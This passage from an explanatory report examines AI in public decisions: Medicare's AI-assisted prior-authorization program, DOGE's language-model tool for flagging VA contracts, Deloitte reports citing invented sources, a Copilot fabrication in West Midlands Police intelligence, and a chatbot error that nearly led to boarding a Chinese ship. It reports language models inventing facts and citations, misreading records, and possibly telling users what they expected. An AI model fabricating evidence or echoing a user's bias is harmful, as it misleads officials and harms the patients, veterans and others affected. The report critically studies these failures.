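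| Denials challenged | Denials reversed | Gain or loss, $10,000 procedure | Gain or loss, $500 injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | +$208,800 | −$960 |
| 50 | 40 | +$124,000 | −$12,800 |
| 100 | 80 | +$18,000 | −$27,600 |

CMS's argument holds for the injection, since the company loses money on wrongful denials even when few patients challenge them. For the expensive procedure, wrongful denials are profitable even if every patient challenges them, unless more than 87.5% of the challenges succeed. The handling costs are hypothetical, and higher costs would weaken the incentive to deny, but $2,400 pays for a lot of a clinician's time.

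The quality score can deter a company from making a few wrongful denials but not from making many, because the multiplier never falls below 90%. It applies to all of a company's payments for the quarter, so a company owed $2.4 million for 1,000 correct denials of the $10,000 procedure would lose $240,000 if it fell to the lowest score. Fifty wrongful denials that nobody overturned would not make up for that loss, but 200 would, bringing the company's total to $2,592,000 before handling costs.

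CMS has stronger sanctions. It can demand a corrective plan, withhold payments or remove a company from the program, any of which could cost the company more than it gained. But CMS has to find wrongful denials through audits, complaints or appeals before it can penalize them.

The program also exempts doctors who make at least 10 requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved. A company earns nothing from denying an exempt doctor's request. A doctor with 10 requests qualifies with one denial but not with two, so a wrongful second denial can prevent the exemption and let the company keep earning money from that doctor's requests.

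This can happen without a company denying care on purpose. Suppose a software update makes the system overlook some pages of patients' records. If the error leads to too many approvals, the company loses income and has a reason to investigate, but if it leads to too many denials, the company earns more and may give the repair low priority. Michigan's penalty fund created a similar problem, except that the state both made the accusations and benefited from the penalties. Medicare is in a better position because it can audit an outside company, but it also saves money on every denial that stands, including wrongful ones.

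### Records from the first three months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the program. In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages of records, which Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington, denied more requests than it approved.

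These figures don't show how many denials were wrongful. CMS chose treatments it thought doctors overused, and companies may deny a request because of a technical error or missing documents. But Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS center running the program, told KFF Health News that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud and abuse. If that is right, many of the denials probably had other causes, such as incomplete paperwork or mistakes by the companies. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* tells doctors that a licensed physician reviews every denial and that technology alone never declines a request.

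Figures from Texas give a rough idea of what human review adds. According to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), officials said that 62% of requests there were approved initially and 84% after human review. EFF thinks the AI systems are denying too much care and notes that Medicare Advantage insurers approve more than 92% of requests, but the comparison is weak because those insurers review a much wider range of treatments. The Texas figures may also show the program working as designed, with software approving the clear cases and people deciding the rest. On that reading, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had held back, so they were not simply accepting its first answer. The figures don't show whether the other 16 should have been denied, and experiments on human review give reasons for caution.

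The records also show long delays, including a request that went unanswered for 83 days. A rushed start is a better explanation for these delays than the payment rule, under which a company earns nothing from a request it has not decided. CMS announced the program in June 2025, named the companies in November and began it in January.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS refused to postpone the launch, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval was against Innovaccer's financial interest, and it meant Ohio would begin the program without the review that CMS was introducing to prevent waste.

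Even so, Ohio doctors who answered a survey in March described patients crying in pain while they waited. One doctor had waited more than a month and a half for the tracking number that accompanies a decision, and had to cancel surgeries. Doctors use this number to schedule the procedure and get paid, so a generous approval policy does not help patients if the number never arrives.

### The October letters

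In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced the release of more than 800 further pages on October 27. Hanson summarizes letters from these pages that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. On February 6, CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Later that month it wrote to Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. CMS also threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, which had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal.

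The March letter to Virtix comes closest to addressing wrongful denials. It mentioned blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the program's guidance.

Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month after the others and that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

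CMS noticed these failures within weeks, whereas the Australian and Dutch governments took years to stop their programs. But most of the letters concern lateness and missing paperwork, which an agency can count, while finding a wrongful denial requires someone to read the patient's file.

As Hanson notes, the letters do not show that any patient lost necessary care. The most detailed public evidence about patients comes from an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. The hospitals reported that procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, so they have a reason to criticize the program, but the delays they describe are consistent with the government's records.

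### Denials that contradicted the patient's records

Doctors told KFF Health News about denials that seemed to be based on misreadings of patients' files. In Arizona, a patient who needed a neck injection was denied as ineligible for procedures in the middle of the back. In Oklahoma, the radiologist James Webb requested approval for a spinal surgery and recorded four times that the patient had no numbness. The company denied the request because of numbness, which its reviewer thought ruled out the surgery.

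The doctors suspect AI invented or garbled the information. That is plausible, since a language model can miss a "no" in a medical note or write a fluent reason that does not match the file. But a tired reviewer can make the same mistakes, and somebody may have chosen the wrong template or opened the wrong record. Nobody has publicly established the cause in either case. EFF says little is known about how the companies' algorithms work, and its lawsuit seeks any tests of their accuracy and tendency to invent facts.

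Friese said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. Sutton did not address the suspected errors directly but said the agency appreciates feedback and will use it to help providers understand the program. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS responds to fears of wrongful denials in general by saying that software cannot deny a request on its own and that auditors will penalize inaccurate decisions.

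If the companies followed the rules, a clinician reviewed each request before it was denied and either made the mistake or failed to catch it. Finding out which would require a record of what the software produced and what the clinician changed. The answer would matter because retraining reviewers will not fix a model that misreads negatives. The company's incentive is the same either way, since Medicare would pay it for the denial unless the doctor got it overturned.

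### Congress and the program's future

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it. Its decision, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), treats the program's founding notice as a rule because the notice affects the rights and obligations of providers and patients. GAO also wrote, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

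In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the program. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the bill containing the ban stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the program running expires on December 11.

CMS says it is not currently considering changes to the list of services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained raised the possibility of adding more urgent services in later years, including air ambulances, MRI scans and cancer treatment. These services would probably have higher benchmarks than a steroid injection, and patients would have less time to challenge a denial.

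## A language model that chose government contracts to cancel

Sahil Lavingia joined the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on March 17, 2025, as an engineer for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. He wrote a tool that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without them and could cancel them. The companies that review Medicare requests can earn more if their software refuses too much. Lavingia had no such incentive, since his salary was $0, but his tool still leaned toward labeling contracts munchable.

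An executive order in February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. VA had about 90,000 contracts, so its employees would have had to review 3,000 a day. Lavingia told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that obtained the tool's code, that the job was impossible by hand and "not really possible" even with code. Agencies often become dependent on a system gradually, as experienced staff leave, but here the deadline alone created a task that people could not do at the required volume, before anyone had tested software that could. Lavingia had no experience in government or health care, and he finished the tool's first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

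In *DOGE Days*, a diary of his time at VA, Lavingia describes the existing method as finding the contract files, contacting the people responsible and working out whether each contract was necessary. His script would read each file, ask a language model whether to flag it and list the flagged contracts in a spreadsheet. The people who knew what a contract was for would therefore become involved only after the tool had classified it. Robodebt had similarly left out the call to the employer.

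### Two passes over the first few pages

The tool sent each contract to the model twice. The first prompt (the written instructions to the model) asked for basic details, including the vendor, a description of the service, the total value and the money still owed. It told the model to write "Not found" for any detail it could not find. The second prompt asked whether the contract was munchable and listed criteria. The model was to spare "Level 0", which was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and "Level 1", which was necessary consultants whose work employees could not take over. It was to flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and any service that employees could easily provide.

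On both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words. According to a note in the code, this was to stay within the model's limits. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI models could accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that VA already had under contract. The opening pages of a government contract contain little more than summary information, so the model often had to judge a service without a full description of it.

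A general instruction before both passes told the model which kinds of services to flag and which to spare. This was irrelevant to the first pass, which was only meant to collect facts. The experts ProPublica consulted said that irrelevant instructions can confuse a language model.

### Where the errors came from

The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Adding up those values would have shown that something was wrong, because they come to $37.4 billion, more than half of the $67 billion that ExecutiveGov (2025) reports for all of the department's roughly 90,000 contracts.

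According to ProPublica, the model reported false values because it sometimes had an outdated version of the contract and sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. Lavingia could have avoided both problems by taking the values from USASpending, a public database that already had the correct ones. Language models' mistakes often vary from case to case, but the same wrong figure appeared in 1,100 files, which suggests a shared cause. These errors could therefore be as uniform as those of a fixed rule. The wrong values may have distorted estimates of savings more than the verdicts, because the second pass went back to the contract's text. Lavingia says VA staff later corrected the values.

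The tool also flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. The model wrote that the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that employees could probably provide it. The prompt protected some of the support that doctors and nurses depend on, including medical supplies and healthcare IT infrastructure "directly supporting patient care". But it didn't specify whether an office's internet service counted, and it instructed the model to flag basic IT support as work that employees could easily take over. Nearly every justification the model wrote contained some form of the phrase "direct patient care".

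In a third of cases, one reason the model gave was that employees could do the work. Judging this properly requires knowing which employees VA has, what they can do and whether they have time, and the prompt included none of this information. VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and the administration aimed to cut about 80,000 of the department's jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that outside companies might do some of the work better. He said he did not want cuts that would force VA to hire many people, which it could not do anyway.

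The prompt did address audits. It listed 17 kinds of audits, inspections and reviews to spare, including audits of medical billing, but the model flagged many such contracts anyway. In one justification it called the work essential to accurate medical records and billing, then classed it as a "soft service", a category the prompt marked for cancellation. A more capable model might have applied the explicit exception for audits despite the conflicting instruction. The internet contracts would have been harder to classify, because the prompt did not make clear whether to treat them as protected infrastructure or as work for employees.

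The most revealing error involved the department's contract to maintain ceiling lifts at several medical centers. Staff use these lifts to move patients who cannot move themselves. On the first pass, the model returned "Not found" for every field. On the second, it flagged the contract anyway, citing a lack of evidence of essential medical work and "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

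This time the model erred because it had no information about what the contract was for, not because of the definition of patient care. The prompt told it to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment. It could write "Not found" for a missing detail, but the criteria gave it no similar way to decline a verdict and reserved "N/A" for contract modifications. The blank record led to a recommendation to cancel, much as an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud under MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system. A line of code could have sent every contract with no extracted details to a person.

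Missing text could also keep a contract from being flagged. The prompt told the model to flag diversity, equity and inclusion programs, but the model flagged very few contracts for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract seldom mention such programs.

### Corrections in one direction

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces Lavingia's prompt at length, including a section of clarifications "based on past analysis errors". The clarifications instructed the model to flag work on managing drugs over their life cycle, backup administrative roles, and extensions of renovation contracts that were not directly tied to patient care.

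ProPublica found that all these clarifications addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought somebody at DOGE had probably looked at an earlier version's results and complained that it was not aggressive enough. The list starts at number 2, and he guessed that he had left out a suggestion he disagreed with.

The prompt as a whole was not entirely one-sided, because its 17 exceptions for audits and inspections protected contracts. Lavingia may have added some of these exceptions after seeing contracts wrongly flagged, but he presented only the clarifications as lessons from past mistakes.

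A hypothetical example shows why it matters which errors managers correct. An agency has 1,000 contracts, 100 wasteful and 900 needed. The first version of its tool flags 60 wasteful contracts and 90 needed ones. Managers look only for waste that the tool missed, and rewrite the prompt to catch it. Each rewrite catches half of the remaining waste, but its broader wording also flags a tenth of the needed contracts not yet flagged.

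| Version of the prompt | Wasteful contracts missed | Needed contracts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 90 | 40% |
| After one rewrite | 20 | 171 | 32% |
| After two rewrites | 10 | 244 | 27% |

The managers see missed waste fall from 40 contracts to 10, so they think the tool is improving. They don't notice that wrongful flags have nearly tripled, because they don't check a sample of flagged contracts as carefully as the ones the tool didn't flag. VA employees did review flagged contracts, but their objections could improve the tool only if somebody passed them on and Lavingia changed the prompt.

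The result resembles sycophancy. People at DOGE who expected to find waste received a longer list of it, with a written reason for every contract. Those reasons could look like independent support for that expectation, although much of the reasoning came from the prompt.

The cause is different, however. A sycophantic model responds to hints about the user's views because of tendencies it acquired in training. Lavingia and his colleagues wrote their expectations into the prompt as rules, and the model largely followed them. The same model could have given different verdicts on the same contracts if the prompt had been different. A less sycophantic model would therefore not have fixed the problem, and one that followed instructions more faithfully might have flagged even more contracts. One-sided corrections are at least visible. Lavingia published his code with Musk's approval, so outsiders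 could read the prompt and see which way it was biased, whereas detecting sycophancy requires tests.

The tool may have had both problems. The model's general instruction was to "be more aggressive about termination" for many contracts with open-ended quantities, and a sycophantic model might assume the user wanted this for every contract. That could explain the verdict on the ceiling lifts, but so could having to choose between two answers without any information. Running the same files through a neutrally worded prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

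### How much the staff could check

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees the list, with the munchable contracts at the top and the others below, and said nobody canceled any "without human review". "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that VA would not cancel services for veterans, or work it could not do itself, unless it had a contingency plan.

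This defense is serious because the tool could not cancel anything, and by June 2025 ProPublica had identified only about two dozen contracts that were both on the tool's list and canceled, a little over 1% of those flagged. The count may be low partly because cancellations were hard to trace. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the reporters looked up contracts on public websites to confirm that each had ended, then tried to reach people who knew what it had been for.

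The canceled contracts included maintenance of a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, blood sample analysis for a research project, and tools for measuring and improving nursing care. The tool had flagged these contracts, but that does not prove it caused the cancellations, since officials may have had other reasons.

The quality of the human review depended on the reviewers' time and information, and there is good evidence that they were short of both just before Lavingia arrived. On February 21, officials received 1,049 contract actions (whole contracts or single orders under them) and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval from senior leaders and report back, according to a later report by the department's inspector general described in Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). One person working alone would have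 had about 38 seconds for each action. Several offices shared the work, but some still missed the deadline, and a director said that senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. VA had a questionnaire that asked whether a contract provided direct care or needed skills the department could not hire, but officials had too little time to use it properly.

Employees who wanted to save a contract also had little room to explain why. An internal email that predated the tool limited each justification to 255 characters. That is enough to say that a contract covers maintenance of patient lifts, but not to explain how many hospitals use them or what would happen without them.

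The results were poor even without a language model. VA Secretary Doug Collins announced about $2 billion in canceled contracts in late February, and the department began reversing some a day later, according to ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities*. A leaked list had more than 870 contracts, but on March 3 the department said it would cancel 585. It said career experts could stop a cancellation they thought would harm veterans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts*. *VA's DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency*, by the government watchdog POGO, notes that officials canceled suicide prevention services in early March and listed them for restoration a week later.

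These events show the process that Lavingia's list entered, but they all happened before his first day, so they cannot show how carefully staff checked the list. The inspector general counted at least 47 orders to justify, end, pause or restore contracts between February and June 2025, which suggests that the pressure continued after the tool was in use. To the department's credit, the reversals mean that objections sometimes worked.

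### The senators' request and the inspector general's answer

On June 13, 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to investigate. In their letter, published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), they wrote that committee staff had found more than 650 terminated contracts in federal databases, most of them apparently for services to veterans or critical operations. They asked what each terminated contract on Lavingia's list had been for, who had approved his code, and how much career experts had been involved in the decisions. At a forum that week, covered by ProPublica, a contractor named Benjamin Ambrose described the loss of his work fixing glitches between VA's computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. He said that nobody left at the department could do it.

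In September 2026, the inspector general reported that VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under review, worth about $1.1 billion. The other 1,775 had either been restored or never been terminated for convenience, according to Mordowanec (2026) in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*. Human review did not save all 1,775. In July 2025, VA had told Congress that it had terminated or was terminating 1,667 contracts, but the true number was 366. Most of the others it had counted were orders that had ended on their own, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. One official said that DOGE representatives wanted credit for any contract that ended.

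Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* that the department had first valued the terminated contracts at $120.9 billion. It had listed a single action worth $74 million at more than $21 billion. The inspector general blamed a miscalculating dashboard and officials who did not understand contracting terms. This error was much larger than the language model's $34 million mistakes and, unlike them, it reached Congress. Anyone who compared the figures with the department's total spending could have caught both.

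The inspector general also found that contracting officers had generally followed the rules for ending contracts (Heckman 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). Those rules offer limited protection against a bad choice, because the government can terminate a contract "for convenience" when it decides that doing so is in its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. An officer can therefore follow the rules and still end a contract that a hospital needs. Department officials said the terminations had no negative impact.

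The 435 terminations cover the whole campaign, including decisions made before the tool existed, so they don't measure the tool's effect. The terminations were fairly cheap. Of the 267 that had reached a settlement, 150 cost the government nothing and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total. Finding other ways to do the work may be harder. GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2026) reports that the department's contracting staff, who would have to notice a mistaken cancellation and arrange a replacement, fell by 15% between April and November 2025, from 3,050 to 2,588.

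### Invented references in a government review

AI errors can also reach governments through the consultants they hire. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an automated system helps penalize jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had commissioned the review from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. After Robodebt, the government had good reason to want an outside check on such a system.

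Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who studies health and welfare law, found that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment in a Robodebt case. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, GPT-4o, in preparing the review. Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee.

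The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, because Deloitte had also examined the computer system and found defects that did not depend on the literature. But false references make it harder for a reader to tell which conclusions rest on evidence. Rudge argued that the recommendations could not be trusted when the report's foundations were flawed.

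Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication, although checking whether a book exists takes a few minutes, far less time than judging whether a hospital needs a contract. Rudge became suspicious because the review credited a colleague with a book outside her field. A department that hires consultants for expertise it lacks will often have nobody who would notice such an error.

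A similar case followed in Canada. In November 2025 The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that the province's health workforce plan cited research papers that did not exist. The province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations. The province had published the plan in May, so a document meant to guide the hiring of doctors and nurses had contained false references for about six months.

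## False and outdated intelligence in police and military decisions

The Australian government published Deloitte's review, so anyone with a library catalog could have discovered that it cited invented books. Outsiders can rarely check police or military intelligence (information gathered about possible threats to guide decisions) because most of it is secret. In 2025 and 2026, false or outdated intelligence contributed to a ban on football supporters in England, preparations to board a Chinese ship, and a missile strike on a school in Iran. The evidence about AI's role is strongest for the football ban and weakest for the strike.

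### The West Ham match that never took place

On October 16, 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham's city council recommended that Aston Villa, a local football club, give no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match on November 6. The group, in which local bodies discuss crowd safety, was following the advice of West Midlands Police. Police forces rarely ask for such a ban. The prime minister called the ban "the wrong decision", and the home secretary asked the police inspectorate to look into it.

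*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector to the home secretary, lists eight inaccuracies in a report that the police gave the safety advisory group for a further meeting on October 24. According to the report, Maccabi had last played in Britain on November 9, 2023, against West Ham United, but the two clubs played no such match. Someone in the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

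The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had given other explanations. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, records that on December 1 he blamed "social media scraping". On January 6 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He wrote to correct this on January 12, 80 days after the October 24 meeting. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot. Other people in the force knew by then, and the committee thought he should have asked them.

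Most of the other inaccuracies exaggerated what had happened in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax. The police report described Maccabi supporters throwing "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that one person had ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. The report also described injuries to several Dutch officers, but Dutch police knew of only one injured officer, who had suffered hearing loss.

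Copilot cannot have caused all of these errors. The report gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000, but the force's own notes recorded about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The Dutch said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later described the figure as a "professional assumption".

### How far Copilot changed the decision

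The dates of the police briefings show which false claims could have influenced the ban. The table combines the accounts of Cooke and the Home Affairs Committee.

| Date in 2025 | What the police did | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| October 7 | Briefed the group in person | Sound, apart from one officer's error about burned flags |
| October 10 | Wrote to the group's chair | Exaggerated the Amsterdam disorder, partly from an AI search |
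| October 16 | Briefed the group, which then recommended the ban | Did not repeat the letter's errors |
| October 24 | Gave the group a written report | Repeated the letter's errors and added others, including the West Ham match |

The group was told about the invented West Ham match eight days after it recommended the ban on October 16, so the match cannot have influenced that recommendation. Cooke writes that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose to recommend the ban. That is plausible for the errors in the October 10 letter, but whether it applies to the West Ham match depends on when the Copilot search took place.

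The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), said in August 2026 that the October 24 report "underpinned" the ban. This does not fit the original decision, but it could fit the later decision to keep the ban, since the group's chair had promised to consider the question afresh on October 24 and the match went ahead without Maccabi supporters.

Copilot's claims about Amsterdam probably mattered more than its claim about the match, which got most of the attention. The police first planned for visiting supporters to attend, and their assessment of the Amsterdam disorder was the "tipping point" that changed the plan. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about that disorder came from a Copilot query. Senior officers later repeated those claims to the advisory group and to parliament. Some were already in the October 10 letter, so the group's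 chair had read them before the ban.

These claims came after the police had largely made up their minds. The force changed its position after a video call with Dutch police on October 1 and reading official Dutch reports. On October 8 the officer in charge asked the group to review whether away supporters should attend. The chair asked the next day for a "slightly more clear rationale", and the force replied with the October 10 letter. Cooke and the committee both found confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Without the wording of the query, outsiders can't tell whether Copilot's answer also reflected the officers' suspicions, as models' answers do in experiments on sycophancy, or was simply made up.

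The police would probably have recommended the ban without Copilot, and they obtained it on October 16 with a briefing that left out the false claims. The force also had reliable intelligence of real danger, including high tension in Birmingham and calls among some local people to "arm themselves". But the Maccabi supporters were largely the ones at risk, while the police mostly emphasized the threat they posed. An accurate account of Amsterdam might have led the group to consider other measures more seriously, such as a "bubble" that keeps visiting supporters apart from everyone else.

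### Checks the police and the council did not make

West Midlands Police had an intelligence structure for checking this kind of material, but some of the information in the October 24 report never passed through it. The officer responsible for intelligence on the match did not help write the report. The only officer from the force on the call with the Dutch police took handwritten notes, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. When the Dutch later disputed the force's account, nobody could establish what the Dutch officers had said on the call.

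The force also consulted too few people. It spoke to Dutch police but apparently not to police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It consulted a national Jewish security charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jewish community. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban. The committee thinks these local representatives might have challenged the force's view of the supporters.

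Human review by the advisory group added little. The events in Amsterdam were on the public record, so members could have compared the police account with the Dutch reports. Instead, according to the committee, the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterward. That request may have made the file worse, because an agency that has already committed to a conclusion tends to respond by looking for more reasons to support it, and a chatbot can supply them in seconds. Asking the police for their original sources would have tested their account better.

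The elected commissioner who oversees the force did no better. He told the committee he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, yet in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted that intelligence.

Guildford has since resigned, according to The Independent's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs*. The IOPC is investigating him, three officers and a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

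Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate's full findings, published in September, call for firm quality checks on any intelligence that officers produce with AI. The inspectorate also wants members of advisory groups to declare when they have used AI. A declaration would have helped in this case, because Copilot's use was unauthorized and the force's leaders did not know about it when parliament first asked. The force says it has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. That ban would have kept the West Ham match out of the intelligence, but not the claim about 5,000 officers.

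### The report on a Chinese ship's cargo

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, 2026, describes an incident from that spring, during the US war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship.

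An analyst at Special Operations Command had written the report with AI. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's account, says that the analyst gave a chatbot information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and got the cargo wrong. In a second step, the analyst had AI write up this result in the usual format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.

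The second step may have done as much damage as the first. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like an ordinary intelligence product. A colleague who saw a chatbot's answer on a screen would have had an obvious reason to check it, but military readers of a finished report would normally assume that an analyst had already done so. Dutch benefits officials, who never saw an application's risk score, at least knew they were supposed to examine the file.

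Officials checked the intelligence only shortly before the planned operation, found the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off. The reason for this late check does not appear in the public accounts, but it may have been the stakes. Boarding a Chinese ship could start a conflict with China, which gives everyone involved a reason to question the evidence. A false report that only added a ship to a watch list might never have received the same scrutiny.

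This account rests entirely on sources CNN does not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's breakdown of its sourcing. Four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military planes were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the command responsible for the Middle East did not immediately reply.

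CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. The model may have invented the components, confused two ships or misread an ambiguous entry. Some industrial parts, for instance, have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a model could mention only the nuclear ones. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or a government chatbot, though a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different.

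The military had principles that might have prevented this. They require its AI systems to be traceable and reliable, and they make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgment. But CNN found that military and intelligence organizations follow different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to speed up the use of AI and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China, and slow intelligence can also lead to deaths. Requiring a second analyst to read the manifest before a report goes out is also a bureaucratic barrier, but it would have taken far less time than launching the aircraft.

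### One source that looks like several

Intelligence analysts guard against error partly through corroboration, checking whether separate sources agree. False corroboration occurs when reports that seem to support one another all come from the same source. It makes a weak claim look strong without new evidence.

Suppose that one in 100 suspicious ships carries nuclear components. A source that examines a ship reports components 90% of the time if they are there and 5% of the time if they aren't. Each independent report of components therefore multiplies the odds that the ship carries them by 90/5, or 18. The odds start at 1 to 99, so one report raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%.

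| Reports that name the ship | Probability if the sources are independent | Probability if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% |
| 3 | 98% | 15% |

A commander with three reports incriminating a ship might feel almost certain of its guilt and order a boarding, but if the second and third reports only repeat the first, the ship is probably innocent.

The West Midlands case came close to this. Claims from a Copilot query appeared in a letter, then in a written report, then in officers' statements to the advisory group and to parliament. Someone who saw the same claim in all four places could easily have thought it was well established. The commissioner relied on the chief constable's confidence, which was based on the same material.

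Language models can make false corroboration harder to notice. A model may summarize ten web pages that copied one another in a single unqualified sentence that doesn't show where the claim began. Two analysts in different agencies may also ask the same model the same question, get the same wrong answer, and seem to have confirmed each other's findings. The chatbot in the ship incident drew on both public information and intercepted signals, so two kinds of evidence may have seemed to support its conclusion, but it is not known whether they did.

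The danger is older than chatbots, and adversaries can create it on purpose. Ferguson's *Misinformed*, a Marine Corps University article on Iraq, warns that people have exploited public information to build "false consensus" during political instability, while American forces increasingly rely on such information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give the leaders of nuclear-armed states "false confidence" in what they are told. It recommends that they examine conventional sensors and intelligence as well as nuclear systems. The ship report supports this advice, since an ordinary analyst's chatbot nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

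News coverage of the ship has the same weakness. The articles in Ynet, The Straits Times, Slashdot and the shipping publication gCaptain, where Schuler writes, all depend on CNN's story, so they add no evidence to it. Ynet also attributes both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, although CNN had only two for each.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Zachary Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the US military's first assessments, finished within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. American forces had believed they were hitting an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base.

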